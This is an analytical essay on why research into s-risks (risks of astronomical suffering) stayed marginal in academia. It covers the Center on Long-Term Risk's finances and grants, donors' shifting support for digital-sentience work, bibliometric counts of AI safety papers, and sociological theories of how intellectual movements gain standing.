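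The Center on Long-Term Risk was soon out of financial danger. According to its accounts, its income in 2023 was £3.04 million, about £1 million more than it spent. Less than half of the spending went on staff. It spent another £441,000 on rent and maintenance, and gave notice that it would leave its London office at the end of 2024. Because it was moving into experiments on language models, it set aside about $252,000 for computing in 2024, compared with £56,100 for computing and online workers the year before.

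Even at its largest, this budget was small by the standards of AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in a single round (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025), about nine times the institute's planned spending for 2024. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025. Some of this money went to risks other than AI, and the two totals may overlap. But neither includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so the institute probably accounted for well under a tenth of the field's spending.

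### Who paid for s-risk research

The Center on Long-Term Risk names Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and individuals as donors. Open Philanthropy awarded it $1 million in 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it over $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

Small donors could not have supported the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on their own. Its *Fundraiser 2020* (2020) lists 28 gifts worth roughly $140,000 in total, about a quarter of the $550,000 goal. In 2023 Clifton, by then executive director, asked for $770,000 for 2024. *CLR Fundraiser 2023* (2023) lists only four gifts, all anonymous: $50,000, $200,000, €350,000 and £30. Losing any one of the three large donors would have noticeably reduced CLR's funding.

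Macroscopic Ventures had far more to give. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later took its present name. In 2020 the institute described it as a foundation committed to using all of its roughly $45 million to reduce s-risks. By July 2022 it had assets of around $200 million, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

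The charity, Macroscopic Ventures, now presents its aims more broadly, and its profile on a jobs site lists AI governance, AI welfare, cooperative AI, fanatical ideologies, malevolent actors and animal welfare. Several of these relate directly to s-risks, but a researcher can apply for money to study any of them without having heard of s-risks. The $15 million endowment for the Cooperative AI Foundation was fifteen times the institute's planned budget for 2020, and it funded a subject that computer science departments could easily accept.

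Some of this money came back to the institute through the Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped pay for the institute's unpublished research on spite in language models.

### What the institute's own grants supported

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 s-risk grants from September 2018 to March 2026. Twenty-five supported research, twelve paid for study, five helped people plan or advance their careers, and four freed academics from teaching.

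The largest grant, $251,060 in 2021, paid for research at the University of Michigan under the computer scientist Michael Wellman. He wanted to extend a method for analysing games so that researchers could use it to design and test bargaining agents. The fund managers disagreed about the merit of this research but hoped it would draw machine learning researchers to bargaining problems and give them useful tools. Oesterheld received $100,000 for doctoral study in computer science, and DiGiovanni about $83,000 for study in statistics. The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed received $81,503 for a year without teaching to work on decision theory.

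Research on suffering itself received much less. The fund paid £9,060 for a two-month project on what uncertainty about moral views implies for prioritising s-risks. It also gave £18,000 to a doctoral student studying how people think about the moral standing of animals and digital minds. Sotala received $50,083, partly for work on the nature of suffering, but the fund managers considered this work only indirectly relevant to s-risks. They were more interested in Sotala's general ability and plans to publish academically.

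These grants make it harder to blame outside funders for the lack of academic research on astronomical suffering. People who gave money specifically to reduce s-risks put their largest academic grants into game theory and technical training. This was sensible, since they expected conflict between AI systems to be a major source of suffering. But a student who used a grant to become an expert on bargaining would naturally publish on that rather than on suffering.

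The fund has also become much smaller. Its three grants from January 2025 to March 2026 were together worth less than $10,000.

### Good Ventures turns down digital minds

Digital sentience researchers also had a funding setback in 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's grant money. That year Good Ventures decided to leave a few areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and by default not to enter new ones in the near term. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring research on the moral status of digital minds, but had to tell researchers that Good Ventures would not fund it. They asked other donors to get in touch.

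Open Philanthropy had already supported some work on the subject. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* and *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* reproduce two undated notices of grants for research on AI consciousness and moral status. The grants totalled about $448,000 and supported students, postdoctoral researchers, publications and workshops. The 2024 decision therefore stopped a likely expansion rather than closing an established programme.

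Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had time to oversee. This had little to do with the quality of particular proposals. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk for many of the fields it supported.

A few months later, an account of the effects on Rethink Priorities reported that the group had lost significant funding for digital sentience. It gave no sum and called this assessment speculative. The group had found some replacement money but no long-term commitments. Its work on farmed insects was more secure because another donor, The Navigation Fund, had promised to keep it going through 2026.

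On 1 October 2025, Good Ventures was reported to be open to supporting work on digital minds after all. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which of its programmes would handle the grants or whether to invite applications. It did not consider the reversal a huge change, partly because it was working with more donors by then. In January 2026, Caviola and colleagues included the news in their newsletter's list of funding opportunities, but wrote only that Good Ventures "appears" to be open to such work.

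### Other donors step in

Some of the field's money came from funders other than Good Ventures. In May 2024 The Navigation Fund gave $5 million and Macroscopic, then called Polaris, gave $1 million to endow New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The centre grew out of a programme that started in 2022 (NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*). It studies animals as well as AI (Daily Nous, *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center*, 2024), so not all the money is for digital minds.

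An endowment protects a centre from changes in its donors' interests. If this one pays out 4% a year, it will provide $240,000 annually as long as the investments hold their value. That is only about a fifteenth of the institute's planned spending for 2024, but the institute had to keep raising its money.

A year later Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund formed the Digital Sentience Consortium. A Longview grantmaker with the forum name zdgroff (2025) announced it in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. Caviola and colleagues described the consortium's funding call as the first large-scale one specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. It offered research fellowships, support for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects. Applications closed on 9 July 2025.

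The grantmaker, an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science, had long thought the subject important but doubted that anyone could do much about it. The options seemed to be more philosophy of mind and perhaps some ethics, and neither looked sure to make progress. By 2025 there was other work to fund, such as applying theories of consciousness to AI designs and testing whether models can report accurately on their own states. The grantmaker noted that 22 of the 123 pages in the document accompanying Anthropic's Claude 4 models dealt with their potential moral status. Only a few dozen people worked on such questions full-time.

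The Navigation Fund later passed its work on the fellowships to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Astera separately plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. Most of that research will probably not concern AI, but any theory of consciousness it produces could help people assess whether machines are conscious.

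### What the 2026 call rewards

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited a second round of applications, due by 24 July. Grants for applied work typically ranged from $50,000 to $2 million, and the upper figure was twice the s-risk institute's planned spending for 2020. The money could pay for new organisations, mentoring programmes, conferences, or posts at AI companies and policy institutions.

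Research fellowships paid $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience in computer science, neuroscience, a related technical field, law, medicine or applied social science. In 2025 legal scholars and applied social scientists had been eligible only if they were exceptional. Someone trained only in philosophy still did not qualify for these fellowships, but could seek a project grant or a career development fellowship, which could pay for time away from teaching.

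Longview wanted some philosophy, especially work on the field's practical strategy, the nature of valence, and how society should respond to AI systems. It was less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind unconnected to these questions. Metzinger's four conditions for suffering would probably qualify, because they suggest features that engineers could avoid building. Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing parts of a brain with chips is a harder case. It gives laboratories no practical guidance, but it supports the idea that a computer could be conscious, which the 2023 checklist of indicators assumes.

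This money makes it easier for philosophers who already work on valence or policy to work with the laboratories. They could use it to join a technical team or to study the benefits and drawbacks of Anthropic's policy of letting models end conversations. Philosophers who write about what consciousness fundamentally is have less to gain. Longview would probably rather fund a welfare test for chatbots, though a philosophy journal may consider their work more important.

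A grantmaker who wants to fund work that would not otherwise happen may reasonably start with experiments. Universities already pay philosophers to work on theory, which needs little equipment, whereas experiments on language models need engineers and computing time. But if theory falls behind, researchers will have more and more measurements and no agreed way to tell whether any of them measures a feeling.

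In one respect, the funders moved closer to the questions that first interested s-risk researchers. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, which announced the call, zdgroff (2026) wrote that valence and preferences seemed especially neglected compared with whether AI systems are conscious. zdgroff also asked for more work on trade and other interactions between AI agents, and on what these mean for the agents' own interests. Someone worried about s-risks could propose a useful project on either subject.

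Such an applicant would still have to adapt to the funder's priorities. The call does not mention s-risks, and Longview preferred rigorous, open-minded research to advocacy for a particular viewpoint. It wanted digital minds, if they exist, to flourish and to promote human wellbeing. Ideal applicants would also understand how the subject interacts with existential risk from AI. This is reasonable for a funder that works on catastrophic risks, but it favours people who already know the ideas of the effective altruist and AI safety communities.

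### Did donors lead or follow?

Good Ventures' decision in 2024 is the best evidence that a few donors shaped these fields, because researchers could not have changed it by writing better proposals. The s-risk institute's shortfall in 2022 also seems unrelated to the quality of its research.

Other evidence suggests that good projects were sometimes scarcer than money. In 2019 the managers of the institute's fund approved a $39,200 grant for research on wild animals, although they did not think it contributed to their main priorities. They said they did so partly because a large amount of funding was available. Four other applicants asked for $75,000 to model races to build powerful technologies. After outside advisers raised doubts about the project, the managers gave them $20,000, mainly as an investment in their careers. In 2023 the institute's income was 50% higher than its spending.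 In 2025 it scaled back its work with other researchers and students because staff had left, not because it had run out of money.

Longview's change of mind also supports the view that donors followed the research. Its grantmaker had been interested in AI sentience for years and became willing to fund work on it after researchers found projects that looked likely to produce results.

But some of the same donors had helped make the research ready. Macroscopic supported the programme at New York University before it joined the consortium, and Anthropic supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* before it hired one of the report's co-authors. Early grants gave researchers the time and standing to write proposals that later donors found convincing. Early grants for work on s-risks did the same, but they mostly built expertise in cooperation between AI systems. In 2026, a donor would therefore have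 found a well-developed proposal on bargaining more easily than one on preventing astronomical suffering.

Donors' judgements of quality also depended on whom they knew. The managers of the institute's fund gave graduate scholarships to two of its former employees, Johannes Treutlein and Tobias Pulver. They acknowledged the possible conflict of interest and said that grants within their network were particularly cost-effective to make. This is often true, because a manager who has worked with an applicant needs less time to assess them. It also means a capable philosopher or computer scientist outside the network could look like a riskier choice.

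## Which explanations fit the record

S-risk research was marginal in academia long before grants drew the people studying it towards bargaining. Five explanations seem worth testing: academics rejected its moral premises, funders and allied organisations discouraged it, the researchers chose not to publish or look for university posts, they had nothing to measure, and there were too few of them. More than one may be true, but they predict different behaviour by journals, conferences and researchers.

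### Rejected moral premises

People who give s-risks priority usually think that suffering matters more than happiness, and philosophers have associated that view with destroying the world since the 1950s. A referee or hiring committee that finds the view monstrous may not look closely at research that depends on it. If this kept s-risk research out of universities, we would expect journals to have rejected papers that defend suffering-focused views, and comparable subjects that don't involve such views to have done better.

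These moral premises did not keep papers out of journals altogether. *Inquiry* published Knutsson's defence of negative utilitarianism, and other philosophers replied to Metzinger's case for a moratorium, which depends on a moral view close to the institute's. Nobody knows how often referees rejected such papers, or how many researchers never wrote one because they expected a rejection.

The premises probably mattered more when people decided what to work on. Philosophers enjoy a well-argued defence of an unpopular view and may publish one without wanting to spend ten years preventing s-risks. Readers could agree with *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* without committing to nearly as much.

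### Pressure from funders and allies

One small community supplied most of the money, jobs and readers for s-risk research, so researchers had a reason to avoid conclusions that its funders disliked, even if nobody forbade them. Knutsson added that people who saw problems might keep quiet because they could lose a job or a grant by speaking up. If such pressure was decisive, academic work on astronomical suffering should have largely stopped after the 2019 writing guidelines, and researchers with more sympathetic donors should have continued.

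Neither the guidelines nor Open Philanthropy's views explain why this research remained marginal. Metzinger, Dung, and Saad and Bradley all published on AI suffering after 2019, and none of them worked for the institute. The institute's staff had produced only one journal article making the case for s-risks before the guidelines, so there was hardly any output to suppress. Macroscopic Ventures could have paid for years of moral philosophy whatever Open Philanthropy thought, but it chose to endow cooperative AI.

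Money was not especially scarce. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation made six grants totaling $221,306 and still had another $600,000 it hadn't managed to give away, partly because it had failed to hire an analyst to help with grants.

Pressure may still have changed what the institute's staff wrote. After feedback from others in the movement, the Foundation cut back its public moral advocacy and encouraged other s-risk researchers to do the same. It also said it considered research on reducing s-risks more pressing, so it might have made the change without the feedback. Either way, such pressure cannot explain why machine learning researchers ignored the subject, since most of them would never have heard of the guidelines.

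### A decision not to publish

The institute had sensible reasons to avoid academia, including the readers it wanted to reach and the danger of helping an extortionist. If its staff stayed out by choice, they should have written many drafts, submitted few, and had reasonable success with the work they did submit.

This explanation fits the record well. Much of the institute's work stayed in private drafts, but staff who wrote for machine learning researchers published at leading conferences. There is no public list of their rejected papers, so outsiders cannot calculate their acceptance rate.

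It is less clear how freely the Foundation chose to avoid journals. In 2019 it published a report on what makes research groups disruptive, and one of the main lessons was that the Foundation needed to address its own lack of research leadership. A team never led by an experienced academic may avoid journals because it doesn't know how to write for them.

Other AI safety researchers have the same difficulty. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that researchers outside universities tend to give three reasons for not publishing in machine learning venues. They say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write such papers, and that they are busy and nobody wants to. The second reason is an inability and the third is mostly a preference, but a list of publications looks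 the same either way.

### Nothing to measure

Machine learning reviewers have no theorem, method or experiment to judge in an argument that the far future might contain vast suffering. If this kept the research marginal, the same researchers should have had papers accepted once they had something to test, and other hard-to-test subjects should also be rare at conferences.

The best figures come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research neglects harm to Black people. Silva used language models to classify, by title and abstract, 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about the safety of highly capable AI systems. Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and about 1% studied people.

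Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered controlling untrustworthy AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Conferences therefore publish little about catastrophe of any kind. Researchers who worry about extinction write about how models work internally, much as the institute's staff wrote about finetuning, so the staff's silence about suffering is not unusual.

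Silva found only one paper on AI welfare. By this measure, AI welfare research has done hardly better than s-risk research at machine learning conferences, and its gains came from universities, companies and journals in other fields. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out workshops and because the AI welfare category was open only to papers the models had already classed as safety. Some welfare papers may be among the 313 they classed as the philosophical foundations of AI ethics. Silva had no category for s-risks.

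The institute's history fits this explanation best, since its staff reached machine learning researchers only once they had theorems and experiments to show. But philosophy journals don't require experiments, so a lack of measurements cannot explain why so few philosophers took up the subject.

### Too few people

At the end of 2019 the Foundation had a team of six, not all of them researchers. It had advised 13 people interested in s-risks and sent its first research newsletter to about 70. A group of that size cannot fill a conference session and has few people who could be expert referees. If size was the main constraint, output should have grown with staff, and other groups just as small should have been just as marginal.

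The institute's small staff explains why it published few papers, and its output did grow as it expanded, but staff size doesn't explain why so few outsiders added to that work. Research on emergent misalignment also began with a handful of authors, and it spread because other teams could repeat the experiments cheaply and had their own reasons to care about the result. Digital sentience research was also tiny when Anthropic hired from it.

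### Two other alignment subfields

Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations are useful comparisons because both developed in the same community as s-risk research, and neither depends on a suffering-focused view. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, part by part, what a trained model computes. Much of the founding work appeared as long illustrated articles in the web journal *Distill* in 2020 and on a site run by Anthropic from late 2021. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what an ideal agent is, including how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself. This work was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

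Silva gives yearly totals for safety papers and the share on each topic, and multiplying them gives approximate numbers of papers:

| Accepted papers at the ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 | 417 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |

Researchers seem to have published about as many papers on agent foundations as before, while other safety research grew. Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared" because its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Over the six years, there were 37 papers on agent foundations and 761 on interpretability alone.

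Interpretability began as a subfield online, with money from donors linked to effective altruism, and still reached the main conferences, though not all of its researchers tried hard to get there. Transformer reports complaints from academics in language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Academics took up the subject partly because students wanted supervisors and funders wanted people to support. If that is right, a subject can enter academia even when its original researchers are reluctant to publish, as long as other academics have their own reasons to publish on it.

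Interpretability had two advantages that s-risk research lacked. Anyone with an open model can run an experiment, and a leading AI company backed the work. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His account supports a version of the funding explanation in which strong encouragement for a rival subject mattered more than discouragement of s-risk research. The count also overstates the newcomers' success, because Silva's category includes older academic research on how models represent information. The 19 papers from 2020 show that some reviewers already knew the subject.

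Agent foundations research counts against the moral explanation. It doesn't require ranking suffering above happiness, and its researchers had no known guidelines for playing down their conclusions, but it remained almost as marginal at conferences as research on AI and suffering. It shares the other three suspected handicaps: few researchers, little to measure and a habit of publishing elsewhere. MIRI's researchers had their own Agent Foundations Forum from about 2015. The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The new site's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or conference, but that they expected faster and more thorough peer review from an online forum.

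Agent foundations also shows that "nothing to measure" is too simple an explanation, because the subject has plenty of theorems. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) give a better one in *An alignment journal coming soon*, which announced a journal for foundational research that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark. They also blamed a lack of suitable reviewers for some kinds of work. The Alignment Journal later began inviting selected authors to submit papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. If agent foundations researchers publish much more there, that would suggest that a shortage of suitable venues was a large part of the problem.

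The overlap between the two groups weakens the comparison. The Foundation's researchers worked on decision theory, a central topic in agent foundations, and Clifton's agenda included questions about rational agency. Academics who distrusted one group may have distrusted the other for the same reasons.

### Are forums and private donors peculiar to s-risk research?

Studies of AI safety as a whole suggest they are not. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, its own research papers and prize competitions. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and attribute part of its sudden prominence in 2022 to money from the founder of FTX. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code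 of practice, draws on their study. It notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes to correct this with public evidence that outsiders can check.

The funding also comes from similar places. Transformer, a publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Academics were also suspicious of the field until recently. Krueger said most had dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

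Interpretability researchers shared these habits and donors, so neither can by itself explain why s-risk research did worse. But the same habits may have harmed s-risk research more. A community that runs on trust offers less to a minority within it, and until 2018 the s-risk group had hardly worked with existential risk researchers. Publishing on forums therefore left the group with little academic standing and less of the reputation within the community that such publishing can bring.

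Another possible explanation is that very few researchers work across AI safety and AI ethics, as a subject combining moral philosophy with the behavior of future AI systems requires. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from the two fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

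The two bibliometric studies define safety differently. Among papers in both datasets, Silva's models classed as safety only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller did, mainly because Roytburg and Miller included general work on robustness. Silva's narrower definition is closer to what s-risk researchers care about, but either count could miss a paper whose abstract doesn't state its motivation.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) acknowledges a related bias. It covers a year of alignment papers and forum posts, but says it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about. It leaves out AI rights altogether. Inoculation prompting, the technique that the institute's researchers helped develop, has its own entry, which lists most of the AI industry as its funder. So even though the review includes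 forum posts, it favours the institute's experiments over the concern behind them.

### What sociologists would expect

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, set out to explain how new bodies of research gain prestige and a stable place in institutions. They treat them as social movements, in which people organise to promote a programme that others in their discipline resist. The theory has four main propositions:

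1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status academics are unhappy with the main ideas of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when its members can get resources such as posts, money and prestige.
3. It does better when it has places, such as laboratories and graduate programmes, where members can meet potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on members presenting its ideas in a way that suits the concerns of their audience.

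| Condition | S-risk research | AI welfare research |
|---|---|---|
| High-status backers | Bostrom and Metzinger wrote on related subjects but did not lead it | Chalmers and Bengio co-wrote papers on indicators of consciousness |
| Posts and money | A small charity, and grants that mostly paid for work on other subjects | A post at Anthropic, an endowed centre at New York University and research fellowships |
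| Places to recruit | Private workshops, forums and a small newsletter | University summits, public conferences, courses and mentoring |
| Framing | Preventing vast suffering, often ahead of preventing extinction | Finding out whether AI systems might matter morally, and taking modest precautions |

AI welfare research does better on every row. The order of events suggests that prestige helped bring in the other advantages, since Bengio co-authored the checklist of indicators in 2023, Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024 and the first large funding call came in 2025. Donors had supported the programme at New York University from early on, so prestige was not the only cause. Backing a way to test for consciousness is also a much smaller commitment than backing the claim that AI suffering should be a global priority.

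Framing fits Frickel and Gross's theory especially well, because s-risk researchers succeeded when they changed how they framed their work. Their work on cooperative AI and language models suited an audience that already worried about bargaining failures and unpredictable training. By then they had learned something about presentation, as the Effective Altruism Foundation had decided to drop the name "Foundational Research Institute" after people volunteered negative feedback and its own staff came to find the name "too grandiose and confusing". The name change left the research as it was, but the new framing in the technical papers left out suffering. Under the theory, this can count as a success for the researchers even though their original subject made no progress.

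The theory is harder to test than the table suggests. It treats posts and money as conditions for success, but they are also two of the usual signs of success, so finding that AI welfare research has more of both partly restates that it has been more successful. Only the dates help separate cause from effect. In MIRI's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), the interviewer described the four propositions as a starting point, not the result of a comprehensive analysis. Frickel also said there that single case studies produce little general knowledge, and he called for explicit comparisons. Comparing four subfields is better than studying one, but the sample is still small and hand-picked.

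### Did s-risk research deserve to be marginal?

Frickel also told MIRI that good ideas succeed only when their supporters organise backing for them, and that the common belief in science as a contest of the best new ideas is largely mistaken. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the original article, points out that the theory attributes an idea's acceptance to social processes and not to its truth. A critic could object that this skips the simplest explanation, that academics ignored s-risks because the claims are too speculative.

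The critic has a good case, because estimates of s-risks depend on guesses about minds that nobody has built, in civilisations that may never exist. Even supporters accept that there is no direct evidence for the worst scenarios. A researcher could get the probability wrong by a factor of a thousand, and no experiment would reveal the error. Universities have few posts and can reasonably give them to people whose claims others can check.

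Sympathetic editors feel the same difficulty. When a reader asked whether the planned alignment journal would accept very speculative philosophy, one of its organisers replied that this could be dangerous for a new technical journal, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". The journal would also need an editor who knew the field. The organiser added that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered.

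The best reply is that academics don't apply this standard consistently. Oxford hosted research on human extinction from 2005. The case for AI welfare relies on computational functionalism, which nobody knows how to test directly, yet leading philosophers have publicly supported that case. A referee can also judge many s-risk arguments without knowing how likely the outcomes are. For example, anyone can check Sotala and Gloor's reasoning about civilisations with more pleasure than suffering. Uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is also a reason to study it.

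This reply justifies some academic work on s-risks, but it does not show that they are as probable as extinction or that many people should prioritize them. A few philosophers and computer scientists could examine the arguments with little effort, and might well conclude that the risks are negligible. The critic's explanation also holds only if academics examined the claims and rejected them. Some did respond, as Cirkovic did to Torres, but most never discussed the subject, so their silence is weak evidence about its merits.

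Roytburg and Miller describe another objection, from critics in AI ethics, that attention to improbable future disasters takes money and talent away from work on harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalised groups. This objection applies to extinction as much as to s-risks, yet research on AI safety grew rapidly at the same conferences. It may have put off individual researchers, but it cannot explain why extinction attracted so much more interest than s-risks.

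### Causes that changed together

When the institute's researchers turned to machine learning, they dropped the moral argument and began studying things they could measure. Their papers then did well, but because both changes came at once, it is unclear how much each one helped. AI welfare research also differs from s-risk research in both respects. It had better timing as well, because by 2023 millions of people were talking to chatbots that could claim to have feelings, while s-risk researchers were still writing mostly about minds that did not exist.

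The effects of the group's size and its decision not to publish are just as hard to separate. Without papers, its members were poor candidates for university posts, and without posts they could not supervise doctoral students, who might have written more papers. Even one established professor willing to supervise students on the subject early on might have made a large difference, but those students might also have drifted towards bargaining theory, as the institute's grant recipients did.

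A single paper could help distinguish the moral explanation from the measurement explanation. The institute's unpublished study of spite in language models is an experiment on a subject close to the institute's original concern. The researchers could submit it to ICLR, which makes reviews public, and state plainly in the introduction that spiteful AI systems might cause astronomical suffering. The moral premises would look like a real obstacle if reviewers liked the experiment but asked for the introduction to be removed, and less important if they argued only about the experiment.
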